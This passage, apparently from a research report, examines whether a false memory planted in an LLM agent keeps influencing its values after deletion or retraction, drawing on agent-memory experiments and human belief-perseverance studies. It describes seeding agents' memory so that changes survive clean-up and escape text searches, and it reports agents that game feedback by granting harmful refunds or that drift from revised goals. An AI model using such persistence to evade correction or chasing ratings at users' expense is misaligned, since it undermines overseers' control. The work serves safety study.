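Yao and colleagues tested deletion in the middle of a Llama-3.1-8B agent's work. An item entered the session from memory or from a tool, and the agent used it in an answer and sometimes in a summary or a plan. The researchers then copied the session and tried a different way of forgetting on each copy. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the item later leaked into an answer, a tool call or a new memory. There were 280 episodes, divided among three sets of tasks.

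| Attempt to forget | Personal facts | Tool identifiers | Workplace, banking and travel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| Delete the memory record | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| Tell the agent to forget the item | 38 | 72 | 0 |
| Remove the source text, keep what the agent derived | 84 | 94 | 39 |
| Remove the source text and everything derived | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the memory record changed nothing, but the researchers had left the session itself intact, including the text that had introduced the item. The fourth row is closer to the release agent's situation, since that agent starts each review afresh with only its notes. In that row, leakage remained high in two of the three sets. The 39% in the third set seems particular to Llama, as the other two models leaked at least 92% of the time.

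When the agent had not yet derived anything from the item, removing the source text ended all leakage. As the agent produced an answer, a plan and a summary from it, leakage after removal rose to between 33% and 97%, depending on the set of tasks. An experiment that deletes a seeded memory straight after the agent has read it will therefore tend to find a clean reversal, even if deleting it a week later would not produce one.

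An agent told to forget the item could still reveal it when questioned. Yao and colleagues took 30 episodes from each set and questioned the agent in six ways. At least one of the six drew out the item in every episode. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough by itself in 87% to 100% of cases. An agent that had not seen the item never produced it under the same six questions, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. In the table, the instruction to forget appears partly successful, and completely so in the last column, where the tasks never called for the item and the agent had no reason to mention it.

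### Acting on a preference without naming it

Leakage tests count an item as forgotten if the agent doesn't produce it. Yao and colleagues instead measured which of the two providers the agent chose after the user had ruled one out and then withdrawn the objection. They ran 30 episodes, presenting the providers in both orders.

The agent still avoided the provider in 80% of trials after the researchers removed the source text but kept what the agent had written. The rate was 100% before the removal and 32% for the control. The residue is 48 percentage points and the hysteresis ratio is 0.48/0.68, or about 0.71, so removing the source undid less than a third of the shift. If the 60 trials are independent, the 95% interval for the residue runs from roughly 32 to 64 points. Rerunning the session without the objection brought the rate back to 32%.

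The agent never mentioned the withdrawn objection in these trials, so a search of its replies would have found nothing wrong. The researchers removed the objection's known wording from the whole transcript and rebuilt the session, but the agent still avoided the provider every time because its own notes contained the preference in other words. Adding the excluded brand's name to the list of forbidden words lowered the avoidance rate to 35%, close to the control, but only when the search also covered the agent's summary. When the researchers left the agent's notes unchanged, the rate stayed at 80%.

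So a text search can work if someone knows the exact word to look for and checks everything the agent has written. That is possible for a brand name, but a preference for speed over caution has no specific word to search for. In the release agent's checklist, the preference shows in the order of items such as "shipping date" and "open warnings", which also belong in a good checklist. An experimenter would need the control's checklist to know that the order had changed.

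This is the closest of the deletion results to a test of value residue. It measures choices instead of recall, it compares them with a measured control, and the effect passes through the agent's own notes. If the release agent had the same kind of residue, it could truthfully say that it approved a release because it had followed its checklist.

Avoiding a provider is not the same as holding a value. The preference was the user's and concerned a single brand, and the agent may have been following what looked like a current instruction in its notes. A changed value should also affect cases that the notes don't cover, such as the internal payroll tool, but the researchers didn't test anything comparable. Their sessions were also short. A stronger model might question a note that has lost its supporting evidence, or it might follow its notes more faithfully.

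Skills can also outlast the records they came from. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted the harmful records behind an agent's skills. According to an automated check, the skills still triggered the unwanted behaviour in 8 of 25 tasks, compared with 10 before the deletion.

Most of the other tests used secrets or facts, and their percentages don't carry over to values. Training gives a model no default door code, so it can only guess once the text is gone, but training does give it tendencies about speed and caution. Those tendencies could pull the release agent back towards the control even if some notes favouring speed remain, and the tests with secrets would then overstate the residue. But a value can survive in much less text than a code can. A single line in a checklist can change every later review, and questions about customers wouldn't reveal it.

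## Influence that has left the memory store: actions, published records and training

Suppose the experimenters delete the false record and the summary, rule, plan and checklist that came from it. The release agent's own store is now clean, but the company has already shipped several releases that the never-seeded control would have held back, and customers have written in about them. The developer may also be saving the week's transcripts to train its next model. The releases, the customers' messages and the transcripts can all still influence the agent.

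An influence can also persist in the conversation after the memory store has been cleaned. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error in an assistant's reply and followed it for twelve more turns. The error could enter the assistant's memory and could also lead a simulated user to ask questions that assumed it was true. A few turns later, the researchers restored the memory, the dialogue or both to a version without the error. They then asked about the error directly and measured how much more often it came up than in a conversation that had never contained it. The average excess was 0.178 with no repair, 0.129 with only the dialogue restored, 0.053 with only the memory restored, and 0.003 with both restored. About 30% of the effect therefore survived a full restoration of the memory, although the test used a small model and a short conversation.

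### Past behaviour as evidence

Many agents save what they did on each task and use similar past tasks as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents: one that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on networked devices. In all three, the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following. If the release agent works this way, the false record only has to influence the first few reviews, because later reviews can copy the approvals from those reviews even after the record is removed.

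Mistakes spread in the same way. An agent that retrieves a wrong output tends to repeat the error, then saves its new output as another example. To measure this, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent a second time, replacing each retrieved output with the correct path. When the agent saved everything or used only a weak filter, the gap between the two runs widened as it worked.

They also compared rules for saving and deleting examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right, using GPT-4o-mini.

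| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Save everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Save what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Same, and delete unhelpful examples | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Save what agrees with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Same, and delete unhelpful examples | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

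An example counted as unhelpful if the agent had used it several times and the results had been poor on average. Deleting such examples helped all three agents when the researchers judged results against the correct answers. When a language model judged them instead, deletion made two agents worse, partly because the model sometimes removed good examples.

The release agent has no answer key to check its decisions against. If the company counts a release as successful when it ships on time, the agent will save examples of its quick approvals and delete examples of its delays. A process meant to remove bad examples would then strengthen the seeded preference.

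Those experiments measured accuracy, but past success can also change what an agent favours. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven models invented histories of earlier actions and the feedback they received, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback, even though it now harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, no model did so. The researchers wrote the histories to make this behaviour tempting, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

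In a separate simulation of 100 rounds, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until about round 60 and then suddenly got worse, although nobody had planted a false record. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. Telling models to treat their memories as references and decide independently lowered the average rate of harmful choices in the invented cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

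*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents under this pressure. A simulated user praises risky shortcuts and criticises safe answers that have a downside, and the agent's responses go back into its memory after each round. Real customers could have a similar effect on the release agent, since they may thank it for a quick release and discover a fault a month later.

An agent can also keep following its past behaviour after the reason for it has gone. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated investment fund for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. They then changed the instructions to favour low emissions but left the agent's earlier messages and trades in its context. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old one, while the version of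 Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced the simulation in *Technical Report* and concluded that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns of behaviour in their context.

Actions also change the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini some time after a planned change of goal. Many recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old holdings. The researchers counted this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. In other cases, continuing what was started may be sensible. If the release agent has promised a customer monthly updates, an agent with the control's values might also hurry to keep that promise. Testing on current customers would therefore mix the effects of the agent's values with those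 of its commitments, so experimenters would do better to use invented releases with no history.

### Published text and true records

The release agent also writes text for other readers, such as release notes, replies to customers and company wiki pages. People and other agents may reuse that text, and the release agent may later find it and treat it as independent support.

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this process with four models and twelve factual questions, each with a true answer and a false one. Model "writers" produced short articles over five rounds, and an initial seed item was removed after the second. From then on, some writers read articles from the previous round, while others read outside material of the same length. In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles by writers who read earlier articles, compared with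 85 of 96 by the others. Fewer of their articles endorsed the claim (14, compared with 22). They were more likely to attribute it to other people, which still passed it on to the next writer.

The figure of 85 is as important as the difference, because the writers in that group never read an earlier article after the seed was removed. All writers kept receiving outside sources, most of which gave the false version, so removing the seed had little effect while other copies were in circulation.

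Liu then tried editing the articles themselves. One article about a NASA briefing in Washington reported that most community posts placed it in Houston. Liu replaced the city's name with "one location" and gave the edited article to a new writer, along with the usual outside sources. The new article again reported that most posts placed the event in Houston, because those sources still named the city. Across the twelve questions, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it when the earlier articles were unedited, and 36 of 48 did so after editing. The edits changed fewer than half of the earlier articles, so the test could have missed a small effect. In an additional case, editing stopped one model from repeating a false quotation.

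Deleting "quick releases keep customers" from the release agent's notes may achieve little if the same sentence is on the wiki. A test that checks only whether the agent endorses the claim could also miss a sentence such as "some teams find that quick releases keep customers."

The company can correct a false sentence on its wiki, but a false record can also lead to true ones, which the company has no reason to correct. Suppose the false record led the agent to approve a release, and the log now reads, "Version 4.2 shipped with three open warnings; no complaints in the first week." The entry would not exist without the false record, but it is accurate, and the company needs it to support customers who use that version. Returning the agent to a saved state and rerunning the week assumes that nothing has happened outside the agent, but customers would still have the software.

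### Training on the agent's transcripts

If the developer trains its next model on the week's transcripts, the preference for speed could enter the weights even if the transcripts never mention the false claim. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set contained about 340 reactions, written as if by someone who held a single belief about themselves, such as being incapable or lovable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

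The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire in which each answer matched one of six beliefs. On types of question that the training hadn't covered, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, when they chose it 16.7% of the time on average. Their behaviour also changed in tests on three of the models. Versions trained to react as if they were incapable were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as versions trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that both could answer.

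Removing revealing sentences and labelling the text each gave only partial protection. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on only the half of the sentences that revealed the belief least, the shift was 4.3 points smaller but still spread to other kinds of question. The shift in Llama 3.1 8B was 22.0 points when the reactions were labelled as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were labelled as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were labelled as examples on a therapy worksheet.

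So a developer who searches the release transcripts for claims about customers might still train on remarks like "three warnings, but none worth missing Thursday for". Labelling those remarks as the work of a faulty agent might not be enough. However, Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, and all the reactions in each set came from the same belief. A week of real transcripts would be more mixed, and mixing in other replies made the effect less specific.

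Traits may also pass through text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes came to favour cats too. The paper attributes this to training with LoRA adapters. That would make it less of a concern for other kinds of training, but the nightly-training system described earlier uses such adapters.

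Once data has shaped a learner, removing its direct traces may not undo its effects. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, shows this for a training algorithm called online L-BFGS. Its state is a pair:

θ_t = (w_t, Z_t)

Here w_t is the model's parameters and Z_t is a short memory of recent changes that the algorithm uses to choose its next step. Data that has left Z_t can still affect the learner because it altered the parameters, which then produced the later contents of Z_t. Stewart deleted some training data and compared the learner with one that had never received it. Correcting only the parameters more than tripled the total error over later steps, compared with doing nothing, because the corrected parameters no longer fitted the old memory. Rerunning the recent training steps without the deleted data recovered the right state exactly, but only if the rerun went back far enough to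 cover every step that had used that data.

If Δ_t is the distance from the learner that never received the data, Stewart's bound has the form

Δ_(t+1) ≤ ρΔ_t + η_t ε_t

where η_t ε_t is any new disturbance at step t. If ρ is less than 1 and there are no new disturbances, the distance shrinks. With ρ at 0.9, for example, about 12% is left after 20 steps. Stewart assumes such shrinkage and tests simple artificial problems, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. The release agent may not have this advantage at all, because each quick approval gives it another example to copy. Its distance from the control could stay the same or grow.

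A developer can instead try to train the shift away. Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in other areas too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on correct data realigned such a model and weakened the internal features most responsible for the problem. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a few training steps on harmless data removed most of the bad behaviour, no matter how long the earlier training had lasted.

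Other results are less encouraging. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate realignment at first, but differences in response length explained most of it. After the lengths were evened out, the models could still be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one type of corrective training worked for two sets of bad examples but had no effect on a third set, made up of bad medical advice. When Shao and colleagues gave safety training to a model that had trained itself on its own coding tasks, its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

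Corrective training adds a new influence without removing the old one. A corrected model may pass the same tests as a model never trained on the transcripts and still differ from it in ways the tests don't measure.

### Residue or legitimate learning?

Suppose the experimenters have removed the false record and everything the agent wrote because of it, and no one has trained on the transcripts. The agent can still see that it shipped ten releases with open warnings, that none caused a serious fault and that several customers were pleased. It approves an eleventh and cites those results. The control agent, which held back most of those ten releases, would have delayed this one.

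This can reasonably be called residue. The agent differs from the control only because someone planted a record, and the counterfactual definition makes no exception for influence that passes through real events. The false belief also determined which evidence the agent collected. It never saw what would have happened if it had delayed those releases, and customers who left may not have written to explain why. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent received a real high rating for its refund and still learned the wrong lesson. If experimenters ignored this influence, someone could plant a false memory, wait for the agent to act on it, delete the memory and leave a lasting change that no longer counted as tampering.

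On the other hand, the agent's reasons are now true and no longer rely on the false record. A never-seeded agent might reach the same conclusion from the same ten releases. To bring the seeded agent back to baseline, the experimenters would have to hide accurate information from it or tell it to ignore what happened. The control's evidence is also selective, because an agent that always delays risky releases never finds out how many of them would have been fine. The false record may therefore have led the seeded agent to run a useful experiment by accident. Similarly, someone who takes a job because of a false rumour about the pay may find that they enjoy the work, and correcting the rumour gives them no reason to stop enjoying it.

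Experimenters can separate these possibilities to some extent by showing the seeded agent's true history to a never-seeded agent. Let c_H be the share of test cases in which that agent chooses caution. The residue then splits into two parts:

c_N − c_D = (c_N − c_H) + (c_H − c_D)

In the earlier example, the control chose caution in 80% of cases and the seeded agent in 71% after deletion. If the never-seeded agent chooses caution in 74% after reading the history, the history accounts for 6 of the 9 points. Something else must explain the other 3, such as a note that the clean-up missed.

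Even those 6 points may not be justified, because the never-seeded agent could also read too much into the history. If each release had a 10% chance of causing a serious fault, there would still be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of ten releases without one, so ten good results are weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. The experimenters could explain to the never-seeded agent how the releases were approved and what is missing from the record. If its rate of caution then rose from 74% to 78%, only 2 of the 9 points would look like justified learning.

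This suggests treating a change as legitimate to the extent that a never-seeded agent would share it after seeing the same true records and learning how they came about. The full 9 points still matter to anyone who wants to know how large an effect a planted memory can have, but a developer deciding what to repair would probably want to keep the 2 points.

The line also depends on what the records are about. Ten uneventful releases can justify a lower estimate of the risk to customers, but they don't justify caring less about harm when it occurs. If the agent also starts approving changes to the internal payroll tool with little scrutiny, the customers' replies can't justify that.

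## Belief perseverance in people after evidence is withdrawn

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people. Many of their experiments deceive participants, and the experimenter explains the deception at the end, a step called debriefing. Debriefing should leave participants believing what they would have believed without the experiment, but it often doesn't. Belief perseverance is the survival of a belief after the evidence that produced it is withdrawn.

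Participants still remember the false information after debriefing, so debriefing retracts it without deleting it. Experiments on people therefore cannot test what happens when a record is deleted. But people also form explanations and opinions of themselves based on false information, and these are comparable to the release agent's checklist.

### Suicide notes and firefighters

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters praised or criticised them at random, then explained that the feedback had nothing to do with their answers. Participants understood and accepted this, but those who had been praised still rated their ability higher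 than those who had been criticised, and expected to do better in future. Observers who had watched both the feedback and the debriefing also kept their first impressions.

That was an "outcome" debriefing, which covers only the false result. Ross and colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, which explained how a first impression can persist after the evidence for it is withdrawn. This was more effective, and generally enough to correct participants' beliefs about themselves.

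One possible reason for perseverance is that people explain what they are told. A student who hears that she is bad at judging notes may remember misreading a friend, and she still has that memory after learning that the feedback was false. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested this with invented evidence about firefighters. Students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half the students read that the successful one preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones.

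In the second experiment, the researchers debriefed two thirds of the 60 students by telling them that both cases were fictitious. Half of the debriefed students had first written an explanation of the pattern. All the students then gave their own views on risk-taking and success. The table shows the gap between the "risky is better" and "cautious is better" groups, and how much of it remained after debriefing.

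| Measure | Gap without debriefing | Left after debriefing, no explanation written | Left after debriefing, explanation written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices expected of successful firefighters, minus those of unsuccessful ones | 111 points | 48% | 67% |
| Predictions about four new trainees | 5.2 points | 15% | 73% |
| The first measure, for five new test questions | 81 points | 45% | 84% |

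These percentages work like the hysteresis ratio, but they compare two groups pushed in opposite directions instead of one group with a control. Each group had only ten students. The effect of writing an explanation was clear when the researchers combined the three measures, but not on the first measure alone. No group wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing, so some of the difference may come from a larger initial shift rather than a weaker response to the debriefing.

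The first experiment did include a control group that never learned which firefighter had succeeded. This group expected successful firefighters to make risky choices 25.5 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Among students who had seen evidence favouring risk, this difference was 51.8 points without debriefing and 36.0 with it, which gives a hysteresis ratio of 0.40. Among those who had seen evidence favouring caution, it was −14.2 and −1.3, which gives a ratio of 0.68. All the students who saw evidence had written explanations. The overall drop after debriefing was too small to distinguish from chance.

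Some students explained the pattern with a general principle, such as that a good firefighter braves danger to save people, or that a good firefighter weighs the risks before acting. Others only restated what the two cases showed. In the first experiment, the students who wrote a principle kept much more of their belief. The difference in the second experiment was in the same direction but smaller, and could have been chance. A principle about bravery doesn't depend on the two invented firefighters, so discrediting them leaves it intact. *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance* reports a later experiment with similar materials, which also found perseverance. After debriefing, students still found it easier to think of arguments for the side they had originally seen.

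Anderson and colleagues did not conclude that perseverance is always irrational. False evidence can lead someone to notice a real cause they had overlooked, and it's reasonable to keep believing in that cause. The release agent's ten uneventful releases are a similar case, because they are true evidence that it collected for a false reason. In their study, however, the same invented materials led some students to favour risk and others to favour caution, depending only on chance, so at least one group must have moved away from the truth.

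### The warehouse fire

A second line of research concerns the conclusions people draw from a story after part of it has been corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had students read messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported paint and gas cylinders in a closet where the fire may have started. A later one stated that the closet had been empty. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who read the correction more often used the paint and gas to explain what had happened. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

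The difference was large, with a d of 1.52. (d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.) Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and found a d of 0.69. Participants divided a total of 60 points among possible answers to six questions. Those who had read the false message gave 21.7 points to answers based on it, compared with 15.8 from the control group, who may have suspected the closet without ever reading about paint or gas. Because the sample was small, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

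The average effect across many studies is much smaller than the original warehouse result, which therefore seems a poor guide to the usual size. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies in 2020 and found that misinformation still had an effect after correction, but it was equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.05, or a d of about 0.1. That average covers many topics and kinds of correction, so some corrections work much worse than it suggests.

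A retraction also has to mention what it retracts. Laurent and colleagues discuss experiments by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers in which a control group read the correction, which mentioned paint and gas, but not the original claim. That group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had read both. The correction may have worked completely, or mentioning the paint and gas may have been enough to make people think of them. A note telling the release agent to ignore the claim that quick releases keep customers would have the same problem, because it repeats the claim.

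*Memory and Discredited Information*, a conference paper by Johnson and Seifert, outlines earlier researchers' account of continued influence as an editing problem. A person draws conclusions from the false information, stores them, and later can't find and change them all. The release agent had a very similar problem with its summary, rule and checklist. Johnson and Seifert found that people corrected immediately relied on the false information just as much as people corrected later. This suggests that editing isn't the whole explanation, because an immediate correction leaves less time to draw conclusions and so should work better.

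Timing did matter in the agent experiments by Yao and colleagues, where removing an item worked reliably only before the agent had derived anything from it. So the editing account, which psychologists devised to explain human beliefs, seems to fit an agent's notes better than it fits people.

### Why an alternative explanation helps

Johnson and Seifert found that a correction worked better when it supplied another cause. Readers of the warehouse story who learn that the closet was empty have no explanation for the explosions except the paint and gas. Evidence of arson would give them another. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, review later work that supports this finding. They also describe experiments in which chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by offering facts and other explanations. The effect disappeared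 when the chatbots tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

Another account, based on retrieval, is that a cue such as the word "closet" can bring the false information to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. If so, repeating the correction should help, and Laurent and colleagues list repetition among the methods that do. The two accounts are compatible, since a memorable alternative may also be easier to recall than a bare denial.

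An alternative explanation can only help if something still needs explaining. In the warehouse story, the fire still needs a cause after the correction, but both cases in the firefighter experiments were invented, so debriefing left nothing to explain. The customers in the release agent's false record were invented too, so their leaving needs no explanation, but the agent's own checklist does. A useful correction might therefore say both that the record was false and that the shipping date comes first on the list because the record was planted.

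### Corrections that work

The details of a correction can matter a lot. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed students a short video of a theft, then asked leading questions suggesting that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the thief took a camera, when he had taken a wallet. In the second of two experiments, 439 students received either no debriefing, a typical one or an enhanced one. The enhanced debriefing explained how memory errors happen and identified the camera as false, but didn't mention the jacket.

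About eight days later, the students took the memory test again. The table shows what percentage of the students who had accepted a false detail in the first test still accepted it in the second.

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named as false) | 77 | 78 | 74 |
| Stolen camera (named in the enhanced debriefing) | 76 | 65 | 18 |

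After the enhanced debriefing, students who had seen the misleading questions were about as likely to choose the camera as students who had not. The same debriefing had almost no effect on answers about the jacket, although it warned of false information and explained how such errors arise. Students therefore needed to know which detail was false. The process debriefing in the suicide-note study may have worked partly because participants already knew which belief was in question.

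Even vivid false memories can largely be reversed. In a 2021 study, Aileen Oeberst and colleagues repeatedly interviewed people about childhood events, some of which had never happened. Under heavy suggestion, 56% developed false memories. Interviewers then explained that memories can come from family stories and that repeated questioning can create false ones. The rate fell to about 25%, its level at the first interview, while true memories changed less. A year later, after a full debriefing, it was 5%. Suggestion had already begun by the first interview, so the rate at that point isn't a baseline for people who were never exposed, but the 5% rate a year later means any lasting effect was small.

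Other studies have had mixed results. Greenspan and Loftus describe one in which nearly 40% of schoolchildren, after debriefing, still strongly endorsed a false memory of either choking on a sweet or being abducted by a UFO. In another, researchers led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that never took place. After debriefing, more than half of those with a false memory gave it up, and only one person both remembered the ride and believed it had happened. But 38% still had some memory of the ride without believing in it. One participant accepted that it hadn't happened but added, "I really still have images of the balloon".

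A 2020 review by Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that most attempts to reproduce the backfire effect, in which correcting people strengthens their false beliefs, had failed even under favourable conditions. In this report's terms, a correction may leave the hysteresis ratio above 0 but will rarely push it above 1.

Debriefing can also leave people less gullible than they would otherwise have been, which is good for them but isn't a return to baseline. *Fool me twice* (2020) followed up 630 people six months after they had read invented political news and been debriefed. According to Greenspan and Loftus, the participants were less likely to fall for other false stories.

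### Attitudes that remain after the belief has gone

The release agent's values matter more here than its beliefs, and the two may respond differently to a correction. A person can accept that an accusation was false and still dislike the accused. David Sherman and Heejung Kim reported in 2002 that people could keep their likes and dislikes after learning that the information behind them was wrong, an effect they called affective perseverance.

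Emily Thorson found a similar effect in politics and called it a "belief echo". In experiments published in 2016, people read a negative claim about a politician and then a correction. They believed the correction but still rated the politician lower than people who had never read the claim, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson suggested that the claim may have a stronger emotional effect than the correction. She also suggested that people may reason that a politician who attracts one false accusation is more likely to deserve others, which they can do even if they know the accusation is false.

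Moods can also persist after evidence is withdrawn. In a dissertation on debriefing, Miketta gave some participants threatening negative feedback about themselves. They felt worse and saw more hostility in others. Debriefing did not undo these effects, which lasted for a day or more. The release agent could likewise keep its preference for speed after rejecting the claim about customers.

### Moral views two weeks after a chatbot conversation

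In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued for following fixed moral rules, and the other for choosing the best overall outcome. The researchers measured moral views directly, scoring each person's attachment to rules and to outcomes separately. Immediately after the conversations, the difference between the groups was d = 0.90 for rules and d = 0.98 for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so about 59% and 74% of the original effects remained.

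In a separate experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked people about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never discussed. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect. So at least one of the shifts extended beyond the original dilemmas, much as the release agent's preference for speed might extend to the internal payroll tool.

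Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had people discuss everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative, in five-minute conversations with a chatbot. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 at a follow-up about two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings barely changed when people chatted about neutral topics.

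The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, which is a weakness in the design because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. The neutral conversations don't fully control for this, because their average starting rating was near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation for their results.

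Neither study tested removal. The researchers did not retract the chatbots' arguments before the follow-up or tell participants that someone had designed the chatbots to sway them, so the results show how long a change lasts when nobody tries to undo it. Retraction makes less sense here than with false feedback, because the participants heard arguments, which may still be good even if the speaker had a hidden purpose.

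### What carries over to an agent's notes

The firefighter explanations have the clearest counterpart in AI agents. A student invents a reason for the false pattern, and that reason remains after the pattern is withdrawn. The release agent's rule about the shipping date likewise remains after the false record is deleted. If the comparison holds, an agent that has written a general rule should keep more of its shift in values after deletion than one that has only logged individual cases. Experimenters could test this by asking some agents, but not others, to explain the false record before it is deleted.

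The agent's explanation is stored as text, so the experimenters can find and delete it, which they can't do with a student's explanation. The model might generate the same explanation again, but so might the control agent, which was never given the seeded memories.

Agents have a counterpart to failed updating mainly when they can still read the false record. An agent that retrieves only a few records at a time could find the false claim in one file and miss the correction in another, much as a person recalls the paint and forgets that the closet was empty. Mao and colleagues found that agents do sometimes keep using claims that a user has retracted. Deleting the original record removes this problem for that record, but not for copies of it. People can't delete a false memory and must keep it alongside the true one, which is why much of the research on corrections exists.

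Lasting affect has no direct counterpart in an agent with frozen weights, because no mood carries over into a new session. The agent's notes can still contain a judgement without the reason, such as "avoid this supplier". An agent that follows such a note may look like one of Thorson's participants, as did the agent that kept avoiding a provider after the user had withdrawn the objection. Thorson's second cause could also apply if the agent can still read a retracted accusation, because it could treat the accusation itself as a bad sign. After a complete deletion, it would have no accusation to reason from.

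Time also affects people and notes differently. The moral differences that Lyu and colleagues measured had shrunk after two weeks, without any correction. A line in a checklist doesn't fade, so if the agent retrieves it in the same situation a year later, it should influence the agent's choice as much as it did on the first day.

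## Retracting or contradicting a memory the model can still read

The company may have to keep the false record for an audit, so deleting it isn't always possible. The experimenters could instead add a note below it that either retracts the customer data as invented or contradicts them with the survey of loyal customers. The release agent still rereads the false record before each review, along with the note.

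### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

Philosophers call information that takes away a justification a defeater. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, explains John Pollock's distinction between two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that your evidence doesn't support your belief, and it leaves open whether the belief is true. Suppose a news site reports that an official got a witness to lie under oath. If two leading newspapers then report that the official didn't, their reports rebut the story. If you learn instead that the site relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest, that undercuts the story. The official may still be guilty, but the story no longer gives you much reason to think so.

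The note about invented data is an undercutting defeater, and the survey is a rebutting one. So a retraction should return the agent to baseline, while a contradiction can reasonably move it past baseline. Many real retractions both undercut and rebut. For example, "I was wrong, quick releases don't keep customers" withdraws the claim and asserts the opposite. McGrath notes that defeat can also be partial, only weakening the support for a belief.

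The record supports the release agent's checklist only through the agent's other notes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains that defeating an early reason in such a chain removes the support for everything based on it. That helps only if the agent traces the chain. The entry also describes a "no-reason defeater", the discovery that you have no reason for a belief that needs one. After a deletion, the checklist could be defeated this way if the agent notices that it no longer has a reason for it.

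### Recovery after a user withdraws a false claim

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects, giving fourteen model–dataset pairs.

For each question, a user pressed the same wrong answer three times, moving from "I think the answer might be" to "The correct answer is definitely", and the model replied each time. The user then suggested ignoring the earlier preference, and finally asked the model to reset and answer from facts alone. Shnaidman compared the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer with the probability it assigned in a conversation without any pressure. The table gives hysteresis ratios calculated from the reported averages.

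| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.76 |
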